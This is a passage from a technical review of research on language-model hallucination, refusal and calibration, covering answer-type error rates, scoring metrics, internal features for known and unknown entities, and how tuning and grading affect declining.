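The gap between dates and relationships is only 2.5 percentage points. Even with 500 English questions of each type, the 95% margin of error for that difference would be about 6 points, and the sample was probably smaller because Shen and colleagues divided the facts among three groups of languages. The paper also gives GPT-4o's overall error rate in English as 22.4%, although the plain average of the four types is 23.8%. Small differences in these figures are therefore weak evidence.

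The error rate for measurements was less than half the rate for dates, a large enough difference to suggest that numbers and dates may not belong in the same category, at least for recall. Shen and colleagues list elevation, area and height as examples of measurements. Their examples of relationships are a person's spouse, father, mother and children, which are similar to those in UnseenQA's questions about families.

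GPT-4o declined about 2.5% of the questions of each type. Among the questions it failed to answer correctly, it declined about 7% of both those about dates and those about relationships. These rates don't suggest that it is more cautious about people than about dates. But a rate of 2.5% means at most 13 refusals for each type, far too few to rule out a real difference.

Many of the errors look like faulty recall. In 28% of the wrong answers, the model gave the wrong date, such as a person's date of death instead of their date of birth, and in 34% it confused related entities with similar names. A model that gives the date of death has learned something about the person. Another 24% of the wrong answers had an incorrect value in the correct unit, which could come from faulty recall or guessing. The remaining 14% included invented values with no clear source.

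### People were harder than dates in another test

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Questions about people were the hardest, and those about places were comparatively easy. Chhikara suggests that models confuse people who have similar names or overlapping roles.

Each answer came with a confidence score. One model, for example, gave a score of 93% to the false claim that Geoffrey Hinton won a particular engineering award in 2010. Chhikara used these scores to calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) for each answer type. The figures below are averages over the six models. In the multiple-choice version, each question listed the correct answer and three wrong ones of the same type.

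| Answer type | ECE, open question | ECE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Number | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Person | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Place | 0.64 | 0.32 |

On open questions, the models were just as badly calibrated about people as about dates and numbers. Their lower ECE for places does not necessarily mean they gave lower confidence scores there. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the ECE falls when the questions are easier, even if the confidence scores stay the same.

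Individual models do not show a consistent gap between numbers and names. For GPT-4o, the expected calibration error was 0.53 for numbers and 0.51 for people, but 0.41 for dates. For Llama 3 8B, all three were between 0.81 and 0.85.

People went from one of the worst categories to the best when the models could see the options. One possible reason is that the models had stored the right name but could not produce it without help. Another is that three wrong names are easier to rule out than three wrong years, since the wrong years may all be plausible.

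The overall accuracy shows how difficult it is to tell ignorance from faulty recall here. Llama 3 8B answered 4.8% of the open questions correctly and 44.0% of the multiple-choice ones. Choosing at random would have given 25%. If the model recognised some of the answers and guessed evenly among the options for the rest, it recognised about

$$\frac{0.44 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 25\%$$

of them. Some of its failures on the open questions may therefore have been failures of recall, although ruling out implausible options could produce the same improvement. SimpleQA also makes a poor sample for comparing answer types, because choosing only hard questions probably makes the error rates for different types more similar than they would be in an ordinary set.

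### What real users asked about dates

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) examined 400 conversations that people had with chatbots between April and August 2023, each with two questions and two replies. Human annotators found errors in 31.4% of the replies. The rate was 60% both for conversations about mathematics and numbers and for those about dates and times, compared with 32% for geography. The study had no separate category for people.

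This is weak evidence that numbers and dates are especially difficult, because few of these questions seem to have tested recall. The researchers grouped the conversations automatically by topic and listed keywords for each group. The keywords for mathematics include "prime", "square", "root" and "equation", which suggest that users were mostly asking for calculations. Those for dates include "today", "yesterday", "tomorrow" and "current".

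Many of the date questions may therefore have asked what day it was. A model without a clock cannot know that, so a specific reply would be an uninformed answer. Some of the errors on date questions could resemble UnseenQA more closely than anything in the other studies does, but the paper doesn't separate them from mistakes in calendar arithmetic.

The 24 topics average only 17 conversations each, so the rates are rough. The models were also old, and nearly all were tuned. Vicuna 13B, an early open chatbot based on Llama, produced 46% of the conversations.

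### An older result on "when" questions

Some earlier research did find that dates were harder than people and places. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (Wallat, Jatowt and Anand, 2024) tested two early tuned models, Alpaca 7B and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, on questions generated from *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007. Both models did much worse on questions beginning with "when" or "how" than on those beginning with "who", "where", "what" or "which". On the "when" questions, text-davinci-003 did about as well as Alpaca, despite having 25 times as many parameters.

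Wallat and colleagues suggest that "when" questions require a model to focus more on time, both in the question and in its training documents. They also inspected 100 wrong answers from each model and found that nearly half of Alpaca's were plausible answers of the right type, such as the wrong person for a "who" question. When asked who painted a portrait of George Washington in 1789, text-davinci-003 named Gilbert Stuart instead of John Ramage. Stuart did paint Washington, but several years later. This is another case of faulty recall, because the model had learned a related fact and attached it to the wrong year.

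These questions were about documented events, so the study, like FactNet and *Mind the Confidence Gap*, does not isolate facts the models had not seen in training. The scoring method also affected the results. On the newspaper questions, text-davinci-003 scored 10.7% when its answers had to match the expected text exactly, but 30.5% when answers with the same meaning were accepted. Some answers marked wrong were correct but differed in precision from the expected answer, such as a country instead of a city.

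### A year that is wrong by one or by a hundred

Exact-match scoring gives credit only when an answer matches the expected text, so it ignores how close a wrong answer is. Marie Curie was born in 1867, but 1866 and 1767 both score zero. Exact-match scoring usually loses less information about names, because two different people's names have no obvious distance between them.

The precision a test requires can also make dates look harder than they are. Suppose a model recalls the full date of birth of 60% of the people in a test, and only the year for another 20%. Its error rate is 40% if the test requires full dates and 20% if it requires only years. That choice alone could determine whether dates come out worse than names.

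Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, borrow two measures of error size from forecasting. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, compares each error with the size of the numbers involved. If *a* is the model's answer to a question and *c* is the correct one, sMAPE is the average over all the questions of

$$100\% \times \frac{|a-c|}{|a|+|c|}$$

sMAPE works for quantities such as ages and durations. If someone has one sibling and the model answers two, the error is 1/3, or 33%. But calendar years are large numbers counted from an arbitrary starting point, so even a large mistake produces a small percentage error. Giving 1767 for Curie's birth year, which is 100 years too early, is an error of only 2.8%. Abbood and colleagues therefore don't use sMAPE for dates.

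For dates, they use the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which compares each error with the natural spread of the correct answers. If *D* is the average distance between the correct answers and their mean, MASE is the average over all the questions of

$$\frac{|a-c|}{D}$$

If *D* is 20 years for a set of birth years, an answer of 1866 for Curie adds an error of 0.05, and 1767 adds an error of 5. A model that always gave the average birth year would have a MASE of 1. A model that guessed at random from the true distribution of birth years would score about 1.41 if that distribution followed a bell curve.

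This score helps separate ignorance from imprecise recall. A model that relies only on its answer prior should score about 1 or somewhat more on real but obscure people. A score of 0.2 would show that a model knew roughly when those people were born, even if it never gave the exact year. Exact-match scoring could give both models zero.

Abbood and colleagues tested six tuned models on 3,434 questions about dates and durations, but most did not test recall. One group of questions came with information from Wikipedia tables, and the other used arithmetic problems and invented scenarios. Some models were exactly right only about 20% of the time but had a symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) of about 20%, so many of their wrong answers were fairly close.

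On the questions with tables, 49.5% of the wrong answers were off by exactly one, compared with 11.6% in the other group. Many of these errors came from durations. For example, if a question gives only someone's birth and death years, two ages at death are possible. Questions that asked for a calendar year made up 17.6% of the table questions but only 5.6% of the off-by-one errors, so this result does not show that a wrong birth year is usually close to the correct year.

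All six models had a MASE above 1, which would normally mean that their errors were larger than if they had always guessed the average. But the paper's text describes *D* as an average over the dataset, while its printed formula divides each error by the distance between that question's correct answer and the mean. With that formula, even a small error produces a huge score if the correct answer is close to the mean. This may partly explain why overestimates on the table questions had an average MASE of 48, with a standard deviation of 335. These scores are therefore not good evidence that the models had no sense of plausible dates.

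### An experiment to separate the explanations

The studies above compare questions that differ in form, range, clues and subject matter at the same time. A better experiment would use questions in which these features come apart. Researchers could ask base models all of the following about the same invented people:

| Question | Form of the answer | Plausible answers | Clue from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
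| Number of siblings | One or two digits | About 10 | Very weak |
| Year of birth | Four digits | About 100 | Weak |
| Telephone number | Fixed string of digits | Many millions | Very weak |
| Initial of mother's first name | One letter | 26 | Weak |
| Continent of birth | One or two words | Fewer than 10 | Often strong |
| Home town | Free text | Many thousands | Moderate |
| Mother's full name | Free text | Hundreds of thousands | Surname only |

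Asking base models for telephone numbers and continents would help show whether the form of the answer or the number of possible answers better explains the difference. A telephone number has a fixed form but a huge number of possible values, while a continent is a name with very few alternatives. If base models gave telephone numbers as readily as birth years but declined more often to name a continent, form would be the better explanation. The opposite result would favour the number of possible answers.

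Asking for the initial of the mother's first name would be a second check, because the answer is about a person but is as short as a number. If models readily gave the initial but often declined to give the full name, the difference in UnseenQA would have little to do with people as a subject.

Researchers could test the effect of clues by asking about invented people and changing only the name, comparing names that suggest a particular country with names that are common in many countries. If clues matter, this change should affect answers about continents and home towns much more than answers about telephone numbers.

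A test would have to score explicit admissions of ignorance separately from repetitive or empty replies. Collecting one greedy reply and 100 replies sampled at temperature 1 for each question would also help. The share of sampled replies that admit ignorance estimates *u*, the probability that the model gives such a reply. If *u* is the same for birth years and mothers' names but the greedy replies differ, the gap comes from decoding. If *u* is lower for birth years, the model has probably learned from its training text that people rarely admit ignorance about them. Each question would need at least a dozen wordings so that one awkward phrase could not determine the result.

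Testing whether unique values are harder to learn requires real facts, because invented people have no correct answers to learn. It also requires a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2, so that researchers can choose facts that appear equally often in that text. They could then compare numbers that many subjects share, such as birth years, with numbers that belong to one subject, such as exact populations, and compare common first names with rare full names. If uniqueness makes values harder to learn, rare full names should be as hard to recall as exact populations, and birth years should be easier than both.

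## How does instruction tuning teach a model to decline?

The tuned models in the UnseenQA test usually declined questions such as "What is the name of Noah Catherine Cooper's mother?", and their base versions usually did not. Tuning could not have taught them the answer, because neither woman exists. Research on how models work internally suggests that a base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that tuning connects this distinction to a reply such as "I don't know". The connection is much stronger in some tuned models than in others, and some kinds of training weaken it.

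### Features for known and unknown names

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of these vectors that show whether the model can recall facts about a name. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is called a "feature" and is active when it contributes to the sum. The autoencoders had learned their features from the base version of Gemma 2.

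The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters complete sentences about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers left out the names in between. They then gave each feature a separation score,

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

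where *f* is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. The researchers calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that worked well for players but not for songs would therefore lose to one that worked moderately well for everything. They found a feature for known names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

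In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-name feature was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent player, on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, and the unknown-name features were active more often, as expected.

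These features come from the base model, so pretraining must have produced them. They also seem to have a use unrelated to declining. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact, some of its later components copy information from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The unknown-name feature makes these components attend less to the name. The feature could therefore help a base model predict text by reducing this copying when the model has no stored facts about the name.

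### Turning a refusal on and off

To find out whether the tuned models use these features to decline, Ferrando and colleagues changed the vectors directly. This method is called steering. It adds a multiple α of the feature's direction *d* to the vector *x*:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

When asked 100 questions about unknown entities, the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B declined some without any intervention. Adding the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them, whether they were about players, films, cities or songs. Adding the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common. In individual examples, steering made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player and invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

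The added vector was about twice as long as the one it changed, so this result shows that the feature can cause refusals, but not how much it normally contributes. Another experiment gives better evidence of its normal contribution. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that tuning repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. According to Google's report on Gemma 2, the tuning data included examples that encourage refusals, which could have linked this mechanism to declining. Such a mechanism might also explain why base models in the UnseenQA test declined much more often after seeing "unsure" in example answers. However, the steering experiments on refusals used only tuned models, so they do not test this explanation directly.

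Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport was played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, and traced which features influenced its reply. A group of "can't answer" features made an apology more likely. The format of a human-assistant conversation was enough to activate these features, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them, and features for known people and topics suppressed them.

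In a very simplified form, the push towards declining is

$$r = b + u - k$$

where *b* comes from the chat format, *u* from an unfamiliar name and *k* from a familiar one. For Batkin, *k* is close to zero and the model apologises. For Michael Jordan, *k* is large and the model replies "Basketball". A base model that continues an ordinary document has not been through the training that would make *b* large. A tuned model might also decline less often if a plain prompt replaced the chat format.

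Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the features. Boosting the known-name features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it reply "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism.

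### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model can recognize a name without knowing the particular fact it is asked for. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, who is less famous, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined the question about Karpathy too.

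*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) also reports a gap between recognising a name and getting the facts right. Brzezinka asked four tuned Polish models called Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to identify famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians in one sentence, with 42 names in each group. He also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise familiar names from the models' internal vectors before they wrote anything. Given one famous name and one invented name, the probe rated the famous one as more familiar about 99% of the time or more, even in the smallest model.

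The probe separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well as from invented ones, which suggests it was not merely reacting to odd spellings in the invented names. The models' answers improved much more with size than the probe did. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another language model grade them. The number of athletes, out of 42, for whom all five answers were correct rose from 0 in the smallest model to 2, 10 and 19 in the larger ones. When harmless omissions were allowed, it rose from 6 to 16, 24 and 33. In many of the wrong answers, the model identified the athlete correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

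The Bielik models almost never declined. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged, although two-thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented people. So the internal signal is not enough by itself to make a model decline.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B still declined. Given the same prompts, it refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, but only 7 of the 42 famous ones. Brzezinka attributes the difference to how developers tuned the two families. That seems likely, though the models also differ in their pretraining and in how much information they hold about Polish athletes.

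### How often tuned models decline

*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) introduced UnknownBench, a test made to study questions about things outside a model's knowledge, and reported that models frequently failed to express uncertainty about them. Newer tuned models still fail to do this, but the rate varies widely.

The largest recent test of this kind, *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), uses more than 60,000 invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen made them by recombining parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry" or "Battle for Wagner", and removed any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They asked tuned models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model judged whether each reply abstained. Jung and Gonen's hallucination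 rate is the share of replies that did not abstain.

That rate was 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also depended on how the question was worded. Across the six main models, it was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant. A question about meaning presupposes that there is something to explain, and many models answered as if there were.

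A model with a low rate does not necessarily decline at the right times. Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models with the lowest rates also tended to abstain more often when asked about common, real things. Replies that decline a question can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 included invented or incorrect information about related subjects.

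Bigger models were not always more cautious. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of uninformed answers generally fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama 3 70B gave more uninformed answers than the 8B model to nearly every kind of question. For questions about where an invented event or work took place or originated, for example, the rate was 4% for the 8B model and 36% for the 70B model.

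News questions show a similar range. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested models on 1,713 questions about events reported between 2021 and 2025, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. A language model drafted about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept those with answers that were hard to predict. The prompt told each model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. A statistical method then searched for dates after which its answers became significantly worse, which should roughly mark the end of its training data. After the last such date, the refusal rate ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These four models show how refusals changed over time:

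| Model | Declined in the first period | Declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% |

The scoring gives no credit for declining, so a drop in score can mark where a model starts to refuse rather than where its knowledge runs out. Pęzik and colleagues recorded refusals separately for this reason.

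Llama 3.1 declined more often than Gemma 3 here, as it did on the invented names. Llama 3.1 8B declined 81% of the questions after its accuracy dropped, and 55% of all the questions. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 declined 46% after its last drop, more than the small Gemma but much less than Llama. Because the two tests used different prompts and subjects, this suggests a consistent difference between the families. Both tests compare finished models, so they cannot show which part of the training caused it.

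### What sets off a refusal?

A model might decline because it fails to find an answer, because it doesn't recognise a name, or because the question has wording that it learned to associate with refusals. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, provides evidence for the third possibility. He put 784 questions to a small tuned model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
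|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts from before the training cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure facts from before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Events after the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model got two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. Zero refusals out of 153 would be unlikely if its true refusal rate on such questions were above about 2%. Failing to recall an answer was evidently not enough to make it decline, but it declined 30% of the questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all of which mention a year. These refusals nearly always began with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

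The model may have learned to give a stock reply to questions about recent years, but the year cannot be its only cue, because it answered most of those questions. For questions about later events, a probe on the model's internal vectors predicted refusals with an accuracy 9.6 percentage points higher than the best prediction from the question's text. The model must therefore combine the wording with something else.

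The obscure questions also differ from those about invented people. One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968. The answer, Rod Steiger, may be hard to recall, but nothing in the question is unfamiliar, so the features that Ferrando and colleagues found would be unlikely to make the model decline to answer.

Other tests give mixed evidence on whether an unfamiliar name makes this model decline. On PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B declined only 1.7% of the time, compared with 62.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. But in Jung and Gonen's test, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 87% of the questions about when invented terms originated and on 68% of the questions about the dates of invented events and works. Those questions don't mention a recent year. Jung and Gonen also counted asking for context or suggesting a typing error as abstention, but the difference is too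 large to ignore. The model seems to decline when a term looks made up as well as when a question mentions a recent year. An obscure but ordinary-looking name may not make it decline.

Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, whereas Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku decline by default. He puts Llama 3.2 3B in the second group because it declined 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. Declining by default also reduces the number of correct answers, since Llama got only one of the 488 questions right and Qwen got 95.

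Kazei also steered Qwen towards refusals. With a strong enough push, nearly all its wrong answers began with the opening words of a refusal, but only about 30% became complete refusals. For example, the model originally named the wrong director for the film *Emilia Pérez*, and after the push it began "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director. Forcing the first word to be "As", without changing the internal vectors, produced refusals about as often. This suggests that the direction mainly controls how the reply begins in this model. Steering away from refusals turned most of them into wrong answers and left nearly all the correct answers intact, so the model had known few of the answers it declined to give.

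The dataset has several flaws. Of the 488 questions about later events, 330 came from files that Kazei designed to elicit refusals, so the 30% rate would probably not hold for an ordinary set of recent questions. The dates on 107 of the answers are earlier than the stated cutoff. Qwen also graded its own answers, though a second model with web access largely agreed. Wrong reference answers cannot explain the pattern of refusals, because they affect only whether a specific answer counts as correct.

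### Training examples that teach declining or guessing

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 questions with correct answers and uses them to tune a base model that already knows 700 of the answers. The other 300 examples train the model to state facts it has never learned. It can lower its loss by memorising each fact or by giving a specific answer more readily whenever it sees an unfamiliar name. Even correct answers could therefore teach it to guess.

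In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the share of tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the ones that matched its existing knowledge. Its tendency to give false answers rose linearly with the number of new-fact examples it learned. Because new facts take longer to learn, a short tuning run may do less harm than a long one on the same data.

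According to a review of related work in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), when a tuned model doesn't know the answer to a question, it imitates the replies paired with unfamiliar questions in its tuning data. In the example above, the 300 unfamiliar questions all come with specific answers, so the model learns to supply one. If the developer replaced those answers with "I don't know", the same questions should teach it to decline. The review also cites evidence that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to give the same answer in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned one person's birth year might be more likely to give that year for someone else.

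To write the right examples, developers need to know which facts the model lacks, but the people who write demonstrations know only which facts they themselves lack. According to Meta's account of Llama 3, its developers first tested what the model knew, then generated refusals for questions that it answered confidently but incorrectly. Because these refusals depend on the model's own mistakes, they can teach it more than to associate certain words with "I don't know". Kazei thinks this method may explain some of the differences between his models.

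The same data would be less suitable for a different model. If a stronger model knew the answers to 100 of the 300 questions, training on those refusals would teach it to withhold facts it knew. If a weaker model knew only 500 of the original 1,000 answers, the data would still give specific answers to 200 questions it couldn't answer, which would encourage it to guess.

### Grading that rewards guessing

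Developers also use test scores to choose between models and training methods. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the case where *t* is zero in the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, one model always declines and the other guesses and gets 5% right. At one point per correct answer, the cautious model scores 600 and the guessing model scores 620, even though it made 380 false statements. If graders subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the cautious model would still score 600, but the guessing model would score 240.

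Reinforcement learning can turn such a grading rule into a direct pressure on the model. If it abstains with probability *a*, and a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

$$(1-a)\,p$$

If training rewards only correct answers, a model that abstains with probability *a* and otherwise guesses correctly with probability *p* has an expected reward of (1 − *a*)*p*, which is highest when it never abstains. Each increase in *a* reduces the reward in proportion to *p*, so training discourages abstention most when guesses often succeed. A guess at a stranger's number of siblings might be right 30% of the time, and a guess at the full name of the stranger's mother once in 100,000 attempts. Training would then discourage abstention 30,000 times as strongly on the question about siblings. This could make tuned models guess small numbers more readily than names, but it can't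 explain such a gap in base models, which have had no such training.

Developers often train models to reason before answering by rewarding correct final answers. *AbstentionBench* found that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining. Jung and Gonen note this finding, and their own results fit it. DeepSeek-R1 32B, a reasoning model, gave uninformed answers to 67% of the questions about the meaning of invented terms, compared with 11% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The two models also differ in size, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning training caused the difference.

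Letting a model reason for longer had the opposite effect. When Jung and Gonen raised the reasoning level of GPT-OSS 20B from low to medium, its rate of uninformed answers about the dates of invented events and works fell from 56% to 38%. Some of its longer attempts hit the length limit before giving an answer, and these figures exclude them. The drop still suggests that the problem comes from how developers train reasoning models rather than from the extra reasoning itself.

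### Tuned models answer fewer questions about dates than about places

Most of this research does not compare types of answer. Ferrando and colleagues divide their results by type of entity, and Kazei divides his by subject and period. The questions in *LLMLagBench* ask for dates, names and scores, but the refusal rates combine them all. Only Jung and Gonen report separate results for dates and places. This table shows the share of questions that their six main models answered instead of abstaining:

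| Model | Invented terms: date | Invented terms: place | Invented events and works: date | Invented events and works: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 6.5% | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.9% | 3.2% | 11.8% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.5% | 12.8% | 16.3% | 24.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.1% | 43.7% | 20.1% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.3% | 85.3% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

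On average, these models answered 23% of the questions about the dates of invented events and works and 30% of those about their places. For invented terms, they answered 19% of the questions about dates and 26% of those about places. Jung and Gonen give this breakdown for 16 combinations of model and reasoning level. Models answered questions about dates less often than questions about places in all 16 for events and works, and in 12 for terms. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite in base models, which were less likely to decline questions about numbers and times.

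Clues in the names may explain part of the difference. A model that has never heard of the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", one of the invented events, can still guess where it takes place, but such names seldom contain a date. Most of the invented terms offer no clue to a place, yet the gap is about as large for them, so something else must contribute. Questions about where a term originated may allow vaguer replies than questions about when, and a vague reply still counts as an answer unless the model abstains.

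These results do not contradict the claim about base models, because Jung and Gonen tested only tuned ones. Their questions also did not ask for quantities, such as a number of siblings, and were not about people. But the results show that models do not always give more uninformed answers to questions about dates than to other questions.

The features for known and unknown names give no obvious reason for a model to decline questions about numbers more or less often than other questions. They respond to the name, so the signal for an invented person should be much the same whether the question asks for her birth year or her mother. A difference could still arise later, when declining competes with the first token of an answer. If a base model replies with only a year, that token may be the digit "1", which can have most of the probability. A tuned model often replies in a full sentence, and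 "She was born in" and "Her mother was" both start with ordinary words. Tuning could therefore reduce the advantage that numbers have under greedy decoding, even if it taught the model nothing about when to decline.

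## What does instruction tuning do to confidence and to the recall of numbers?

A tuned model can decline more questions than its base model and still be worse calibrated on the ones it answers. Tuning also seems to make some models worse at recalling numbers they learned in pretraining, such as the area of a lake. Both effects vary a lot between models.

### Fewer wrong answers, worse calibration

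Suppose a base model answers 1,000 questions, 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar. It assigns a probability of 90% to each answer on the familiar questions and gets 450 right. It assigns 10% to each answer on the unfamiliar questions and gets 50 right. After tuning, the model declines 400 of the unfamiliar questions. It answers the other 600 as accurately as before, but assigns a probability of 98% to each answer.

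| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 460 |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 140 |
| Declined | 0 | 400 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 50% | 77% |
| Average confidence | 50% | 98% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.21 |

The tuned model makes 360 fewer mistakes, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 21 percentage points. Declining to answer did not cause that gap, because the model would still be calibrated if it had kept its old probabilities for the 600 questions. Someone who reads only the answers is better off with the tuned model. But a program can no longer use the probabilities to filter out weak answers, because the model assigns 98% to both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

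### Separating the tuning from the chat template

OpenAI stated in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that reinforcement learning from human feedback could reduce calibration, according to *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025).

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effects of tuning and of the chat template separately in six pairs of base and tuned models. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and took each model's confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. This table shows the ECE:

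| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Tuning added 0.131 to the average error and the chat template added another 0.027, so tuning accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template. The tuned models therefore knew or recognised slightly more answers, but their probabilities were a worse guide to which answers were right.

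The paper describes an expected calibration error (ECE) that counts all four options, but the figures look more like an ECE for the chosen option alone. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right. If it had put all its probability on one letter each time, its ECE would be about 0.21 with all four options counted and 0.42 with only the chosen one. The reported value is 0.42. If that value does cover only the chosen option, the model was almost certain of nearly every answer, including the wrong ones.

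Calibration may also depend on the kind of tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base Mistral 7B with two tuned descendants, measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. The descendant tuned only on example responses, with the same kind of prediction loss as pretraining, stayed closer to the base model's calibration. The one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their theory that the prediction loss produces calibration, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

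### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly how confident they were, in three ways: P(True), a percentage from 0 to 100, and a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They proposed each of the four options in turn, so only a quarter of the proposed answers were correct. A model that always replied "85%" would therefore have an ECE of 0.60.

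They then tested whether it mattered who had given the answer. In one version of the prompt, the proposed answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it. In the other, it appeared in the user's turn. The table shows the average ECE for the six models:

| Measure | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
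| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The tuned models were worse calibrated than the base models on all three measures, although the base models' percentages and phrases were also poorly calibrated. The chat template had a less consistent effect. With P(True), it lowered the error for three of the six models when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

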